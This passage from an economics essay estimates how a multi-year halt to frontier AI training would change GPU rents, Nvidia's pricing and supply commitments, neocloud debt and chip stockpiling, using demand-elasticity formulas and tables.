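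The safety measures that followed also need chips. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in RL training or tests, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored inference.

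## A lasting halt to frontier training, worked through with numbers

The pauses of 2026 were too short to show what a long halt would do to chip prices, but the earlier cases supply enough numbers for a rough calculation. Suppose AI companies stop frontier training for several years, by agreement or by law, and keep serving their finished models. Buyers would end up with more computation per dollar only if all of the following happened:

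- The halt removed a large share of the demand for chips.
- Other uses did not take up the freed chips at close to the old price.
- Sellers cut their prices instead of only making fewer chips.
- The price cut was worth more than the improvements buyers lost because work on new designs slowed.

### How much demand would disappear

A halt could free from about a tenth to more than half of a leading company's computing, depending on what the halt covers. Amodei's estimate implies about half for the whole industry. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on AI's energy use, estimates that training accounts for 30–40% of the electricity AI consumes and projects that this share will fall.

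Nvidia's exposure may be smaller. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Colette Kress's forecast that AI labs would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year. If the labs use two-thirds of their computing for training, experiments and internal work, as Anthropic does, a halt would affect about a sixth of Nvidia's sales. The true share is probably higher, because Google, Meta and other large buyers also train frontier models. Kress called Nvidia's systems "fungible and durable", meaning other customers could use them if a lab cut its plans. Whether those customers would pay the same price depends on how much more computing they want.

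### Rents in the first months

At first, the number of chips in the world hardly changes, so rents have to fall until the remaining customers use all of them. How far rents fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. A 1% lower rent raises use by about 1% if e is 1, and by about 2% if e is 2.

Suppose customers want A × r⁻ᵉ chip-hours at a rent of r, where A measures the size of the market. A halt that removes a share s of demand multiplies A by (1 − s). For customers to use the same number of chip-hours as before,

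new rent / old rent = (1 − s)^(1/e).

The table shows how much rents fall for three sizes of halt.

| Share of demand removed | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (largest runs only) | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 35% | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| 50% (all training and experiments) | 75% | 50% | 29% |

The largest fall in the table would cut the rent on an H100 from $3 an hour to $0.75, about the level at which the owner in the earlier example would switch it off.

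The formula assumes that everyone willing to pay the old rent already has a chip. In a shortage, some customers are still waiting. If they want another 20% of the existing stock at the old rent, a halt that removes 35% of demand leaves only 15% of the chips without a user. At e = 1, rents then fall by 15%.

### How strongly customers respond to lower prices

The best estimates of elasticity are for tokens, not chip-hours. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy tokens from many providers. They compared providers' daily sales of the same open-source model, which several providers often run at different prices. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more tokens sold.

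Some of those tokens came from customers who switched providers, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the market as a whole responds much less in the short run. The response could be larger over several years, since companies need time to find uses for AI.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) grouped the models into 20 products and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the wider market. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts an elasticity above 1 because cheaper computing makes new applications worthwhile.

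A large discount in the summer of 2026 looks like stronger evidence. OpenAI cut the list prices of two models, Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, and OpenRouter customers got another 50% off until 14 August. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. If price alone had caused these increases, the elasticity would have been 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

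But about three-quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models. Both models were also only a few weeks old. After the extra discount ended and prices doubled, daily use of the two models was 38% higher than during the discount, so something other than price was driving much of the growth.

Business spending suggests that demand responds less strongly to price. Ramp found that American businesses paid $0.68 per million tokens in September, down 41% from $1.15 in March (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Yet the 1% of companies that spend most on AI cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Part of the price fall came from customers choosing cheaper models, so these figures do not measure elasticity directly.

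Demand for chip-hours can be less sensitive to price than demand for tokens, because chips account for only part of a token's price. Serving paying customers cost Anthropic at most $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15% of its revenue. If chip rents halved and Anthropic passed on only the money it saved, its token prices would fall by about 7%. At a token elasticity of 1.1, customers would then use about 9% more tokens, and serving those extra tokens would fill very few of the freed chips.

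Anthropic could also halve its token prices and keep the same percentage margin. Customers would then use about 2.1 times as many tokens. Competition makes some price cuts likely. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* describes the Luna and Terra price cuts as passing on savings from more efficient models.

An elasticity of 0.5 to 1 therefore seems a reasonable guess for the first months. In that range, a halt that removes 35% of demand lowers rents by 35–58% if nobody is waiting for chips and demand for inference stays the same.

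### Growth in demand for finished models

Demand for inference has grown. Weekly token sales through OpenRouter tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, by Lisk's count. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter.

If the remaining demand grows by a share a each year and the stock of chips by a share k, rents are back at their old level after

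ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln((1 + a) / (1 + k)) years.

Elasticity affects how far rents fall but not how long they take to recover.

| Yearly growth in other demand | Yearly growth in the stock of chips | Recovery if the halt removes 35% | Recovery if the halt removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 7 months | 12 months |
| 100% | 60% | 23 months | 37 months |
| 50% | 60% | None | None |

The growth rates are illustrative, but the length of the recovery depends heavily on new supply. Chips ordered before the halt would keep arriving after it. If other demand doubled every year, the recovery would take about three times as long with a stock growing by 60% a year as with a fixed stock.

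Token growth also overstates growth in chip demand, because software improvements let each chip produce more tokens. Spending barely grew in August and September, according to Ramp's figures, which suggests that a doubling every year is not assured either.

Much of the demand for inference could probably keep growing for a while without new frontier models, though a halt might slow that growth by cutting off the supply of better ones. Users move quickly to new models. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed the previous February. But most major releases did not noticeably lift total token use above its trend, and most tokens came from models well below the best available. In Ramp's data, frontier models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September 2026.

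### Whether Nvidia would cut prices or output

If chip rents fall and stay low, the most anyone will pay for a new chip falls by a larger percentage. Nvidia could respond by charging less or by selling fewer chips.

In the simplest model of a seller with market power, the most profitable gross margin is 1/E, where E is the elasticity of demand for new chips. A 75% margin corresponds to E = 1.33. The number of customers doesn't affect this margin, so if half of them leave and the rest are as sensitive to price as before, the seller does best by keeping its price and making half as many chips. Nvidia did something similar with graphics cards in 2018.

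The result changes if the seller has to pay for components it no longer needs. Suppose Nvidia planned to sell 100 chips that cost $25 each to make for $100 each, and a halt removes half of the demand. To sell all 100, it would have to lower the price to $59.

| | Chips sold | Profit if it can cancel surplus components | Profit if it has to pay for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price at $100 | 50 | $3,750 | $2,500 |
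| Cut the price to $59 | 100 | $3,450 | $3,450 |

The last column matters because Nvidia has $390 billion in supply commitments. According to Tom's Hardware, $203 billion of that is due in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion in later years. The amount due in fiscal 2028 more than doubled in one quarter, from the $87 billion listed in Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026).

The $203 billion is about what Nvidia would expect to spend on the products it sells in fiscal 2028. Revenue should be a little over $400 billion in fiscal 2027, and Nvidia has forecast growth of about 75% for fiscal 2028. At a gross margin of 72–73%, the direct cost of fiscal 2028 sales would be roughly $200 billion. If a halt cut the number of chips sold to half of what Nvidia had planned, it would have about $100 billion of surplus components and capacity.

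Nvidia could afford to lose that much. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) gives Nvidia's operating profit for the quarter to October 2026 as $77.5 billion, so $100 billion is about four months of profit at that rate. The loss would probably be smaller, because much of the recent increase came from multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia could keep some of that memory for later chips, and suppliers might agree to delay deliveries.

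Cheap chips would also compete with Nvidia's later chips for as long as they stayed in use. In the example, if Nvidia cannot cancel its component orders, the lower price earns it an extra $950 on 50 extra chips, or $19 each. A later sale at the full price earns $75. If more than about one in four of the extra chips replaces such a sale, Nvidia would have done better to keep its price at $100 and leave the components unused.

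The elasticity of 1.33 is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that Nvidia has set the price that maximizes its short-run profit, but Nishball and colleagues argue that Nvidia could charge considerably more. If they are right, buyers are less sensitive to price than the margin suggests. If E were below 1, selling 100 chips would bring in less money than selling 50, and Nvidia would have no reason to cut prices, even to use up components it had already paid for.

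Nvidia would therefore probably reduce output first and offer discounts where it could not get out of its commitments. If it tried to sell everything instead, it would have to cut prices by about 28% after losing 35% of demand, or 41% after losing half. Buyers would then get 1.4 to 1.7 times as many new chips per dollar. They would get twice as many only if demand fell further or buyers responded less to lower prices.

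### Guarantees and the neoclouds' debts

Another reason for Nvidia to avoid flooding the market is that it has promised to support some of the companies that rent out its chips. Its maximum exposure under all its guarantees is $118 billion, of which $105 billion relates to a data-centre complex in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years.

A halt in 2027 would not immediately trigger the Ohio payments. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) explains that the guarantee takes effect for each of nine buildings when that building is ready for use, starting in fiscal 2029. Nvidia would then owe money only if its partners failed to meet their obligations. Its exposure shrinks over the 20 years as OpenAI pays its rent, and Nvidia has so far paid nothing under any guarantee.

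The $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds depend more directly on rents. Under this programme, Nvidia offered to rent capacity that a neocloud could not rent to others, which made it easier for the neocloud to borrow. In return, Nvidia was to get half of the neocloud's revenue above a threshold, according to CNA. CNA was relaying a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had paused some of these deals in August. If Nvidia has guaranteed $3 an hour and the market rent falls to $2, it loses $1 on every hour it takes over, even if it finds another customer. Each chip Nvidia sells cheaply lowers rents a little more and adds to that loss.

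*500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss* (2026) notes that these agreements take effect only once the neocloud has raised its financing and the capacity is running. If a halt frightened lenders, some of the agreements would therefore never take effect, and the chip sales that depended on the loans would not happen.

Lenders were already cautious before the winter. Banks and investment firms had made nonbinding offers of up to $500 billion to finance purchases by Nvidia's customers, but had provided no money by November. Nvidia had wanted to guarantee up to 25% of a project's cost, but investors were asking for more when the borrower was weak. Marc Rowan, who runs the investment firm Apollo, said many neoclouds would struggle to get financing without Nvidia's guarantees.

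Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley has identified up to $300 billion of neocloud bonds as vulnerable if token prices don't hold up. Tully (2025), in *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks*, describes how such debts could affect the chip market. If neoclouds' customers stopped renting, lenders would repossess the chips that secured the loans and sell them. Used chips would then become cheap, as routers did in 2001, even if Nvidia held its own prices, and its new chips would have to compete with them.

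Customers also owed Nvidia $81 billion for chips it had already delivered. A vendor in that position might give its customers more time to pay or lend them more to keep them solvent, since a bankruptcy would cost it both the debt and a share of its future sales.

### The price cut compared with lost progress

Suppose a halt raises computation per dollar by a factor of J at once but slows its yearly growth from g to h. Buyers are ahead until J(1 + h)ᵗ falls below (1 + g)ᵗ, which happens after

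t = ln J / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)) years.

If prices halve (J = 2) and growth slows from 35% to 10% a year, buyers stay ahead for 3.4 years. If growth slows from 49%, Epoch AI's current estimate, they stay ahead for 2.3 years. Epoch's confidence interval of 36% to 66% gives a range of 3.3 to 1.7 years.

The next table uses g = 49%.

| Gain in computation per dollar | Growth slows to 0% | Growth slows to 10% | Growth slows to 30% |
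|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 times | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 4 times | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 10.2 years |

How much chip design would slow matters as much as how far prices would fall, but a lack of money need not slow design much. If Nvidia had sold half as much of everything at half the price in the quarter to October 2026, its revenue would have been about $29 billion and its direct costs about $15 billion. The remaining $14 billion would still have covered its operating expenses, including research, of about $9 billion, though a large charge for surplus components would have caused a loss.

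Designs for the next few years are already under way, so growth might stay close to 49% at first. But Nvidia could finish a new chip and delay selling it, as it did in 2018. Fewer customers would also need the fastest chip if nobody were training frontier models.

Halving Nvidia's prices makes a complete new data centre only 1.28 times as cost-effective, because the building and power still cost the same. A chip that does twice as much work with the same electricity saves more, because it also halves the building and power needed for each computation. If better designs improve the whole site as quickly as they improve the chips, then with J = 1.28, g = 49% and h = 10%, buyers are ahead for less than ten months.

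Over longer periods, a twofold gain is small. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, although it costs 5.5 times as much. Software has contributed too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that pace, the price halves in four to five months. A training halt would probably slow this decline too, since some of it comes from training better small models.

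### Rival chips and the margin

Competition might have reduced Nvidia's margin even without a halt. In late 2025, Tully put the gross margins of rivals AMD and Intel at just under 50% and 30%. If Nvidia's margin fell to AMD's level, its prices would roughly halve. In Amazon's 2024 annual report, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that AI would not stay as expensive as it was with one main chip supplier. Alternatives include Amazon's own accelerator, Trainium, and Google's TPU.

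If Nvidia's margin would have fallen anyway, a halt only makes prices fall sooner. Suppose competition would have halved Nvidia's prices gradually over five years, adding about 15% a year to the growth in computation per dollar. A halt that halves prices at once but slows growth from other sources from 49% to 10% a year then leaves buyers ahead for 1.6 years, compared with 2.3 years if the margin would otherwise have held. After five years, prices would have halved either way, and buyers get less than a quarter of the computation per dollar they would have had without the halt.

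This objection is strong only if competition would have worked that fast. Nvidia's margin was still about 75% in October 2026, years after Google and Amazon began using their own chips, and the company did not expect a large fall. The 49% trend already includes some of the effect of competition, because Epoch counts the custom chips that large companies use instead of Nvidia's.

A halt could also weaken competition. AMD and smaller chip designers need sales to pay for their next designs, and they would be competing with discounted Nvidia chips that most developers already know how to use. Google and Amazon could keep designing chips to meet demand from their own businesses. If AMD or some of the smaller designers gave up, Nvidia might find it easier to restore its margin when demand returned.

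### Who would buy cheap chips

Companies that serve models would be the most likely buyers, since they already have customers, software and data centres. Developers who adapt existing models or train small ones would also benefit, as would universities and companies that use accelerators for scientific computing. Most of them would rent chips by the hour.

If the halt covered only some companies or countries, the others could rent the freed chips and continue frontier training. The halt would then remove less demand, and prices would fall less. A limit on the size of a single run would leave a similar loophole, because developers could use the chips for more runs just below the limit. Cheaper computation would benefit permitted users, but it would also make both workarounds more tempting and the halt harder to enforce.

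Some buyers might stockpile chips for the end of the halt. Suppose a company expects training to resume in T years and Nvidia's old margin to return at the same time. A dollar spent now buys J times as much capacity as it did before the halt. If the company instead invests the dollar at a yearly return of d, it will have (1 + d)ᵀ dollars to spend on chips that have improved by a factor of (1 + h)ᵀ. Ignoring storage and wear, buying now is better if

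J > ((1 + d)(1 + h))ᵀ.

Assume a return of 15% and chips that improve by 10% a year. If enough buyers had the money and trusted the end date, their purchases would keep the price of a new chip from falling by more than a factor of 1.27 in a one-year halt, 1.60 in a two-year halt and 2.02 in a three-year halt. The two-year limit is a drop of about 38%.

Under these assumptions, buyers end up worse off however long the halt lasts. Stockpilers limit how much buyers can gain, and that limit grows by a factor of 1.27 for each year of the halt, while the progress lost grows by a factor of 1.35 (1.49 divided by 1.10). Prices would also start to rise before the halt ends, because the limit depends on the time remaining.

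In practice, stockpilers would not know whether the halt would end on time, and a government might count or restrict large stores of chips. Unused chips also earn nothing. Buying chips and renting them out until training resumes would make more sense, so the largest stockpile would be accelerators running inference. When the halt ended, their owners could move them back to training within weeks if the chips were in clusters with fast enough networks.

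### Prices after training resumes

Once training resumed, prices could rise above their old level. Suppose the halt removes 35% of demand and other uses grow until they occupy every chip. If training then returns at its old size, customers at the old rent would want 35% more chip-hours than exist. In the first months, rents would have to rise by 35% if e = 1, or by 82% if e = 0.5.

How long such a shortage lasted would depend on what chipmakers had done during the halt. If Nvidia had kept taking delivery of its $390 billion of supplies and sold the finished chips cheaply, the stock of chips would be larger and the rebound smaller. If it had cut orders to protect its price, suppliers might have postponed new factories and packaging lines. Manufacturing lead times alone could make a shortage last a year or more. Rents could rise even for old chips, as they did for the H100 in 2026.

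Companies that bought chips or signed long rental contracts during the halt would keep their low costs after prices rose. A new company that wanted to start training only when the halt ended would pay the higher price. It would benefit from the halt only through any improvements chipmakers had made in the meantime.

### A data-centre moratorium or an investment crash

The calculations so far assume that only training stops. Other kinds of halt could move rents and chip prices in different directions.

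| Type of halt | Rent for existing chips | Price of new chips | Likely buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training stops | Falls until other uses grow | Falls less than rents, or Nvidia sells fewer | Companies that serve models |
| Governments stop new data centres | Rises | Falls, except for the most power-efficient chips | Owners of existing data centres |
| Investors stop funding AI | Falls furthest | Falls, and used chips fall further | The few companies with cash |

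A moratorium on new data centres would let existing chips keep running and would still allow training. As demand grew, customers would compete for a fixed amount of space and power, so rents would rise. Nvidia would lose the buyers who had nowhere to install new chips. Owners of existing sites would still want the most efficient chips, because replacing old ones would be their main way to get more computation from the same power supply. The chips they removed would be cheap, but buyers would have trouble finding anywhere to run them.

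In November 2026, the investment bank Nomura thought such a moratorium unlikely at the federal level but a temporary pause in some states possible, according to Business Today. Candidates who had campaigned for a temporary pause had just won in Texas and Georgia. Baird, another investment bank, saw a risk that customers would cut orders in advance and put the exposure at 10–30%. If Nvidia lost that share of demand, it would have to cut prices by 8–24% to sell the same number of chips, according to the model with E = 1.33. Builders might instead move to other states, and Nvidia would then lose far fewer sales.

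An investment crash would cause the largest fall in prices. If training made up half of demand and stopped, and a fifth of the remaining demand also disappeared, rents would fall by 60% at e = 1. Neoclouds that could not refinance their debts would have to sell chips, and few companies could buy them.

Stockpilers would also support prices less, because they would demand a higher return. If they wanted 40% a year instead of 15%, the price of a new chip could fall by 58% rather than 38% in a slump that everyone expected to last two years. Buyers would then get 2.4 times as many chips for the same money, a larger gain than in an orderly training halt, but Nvidia and its rivals would also be more likely to cut research, as Cisco did after 2001.
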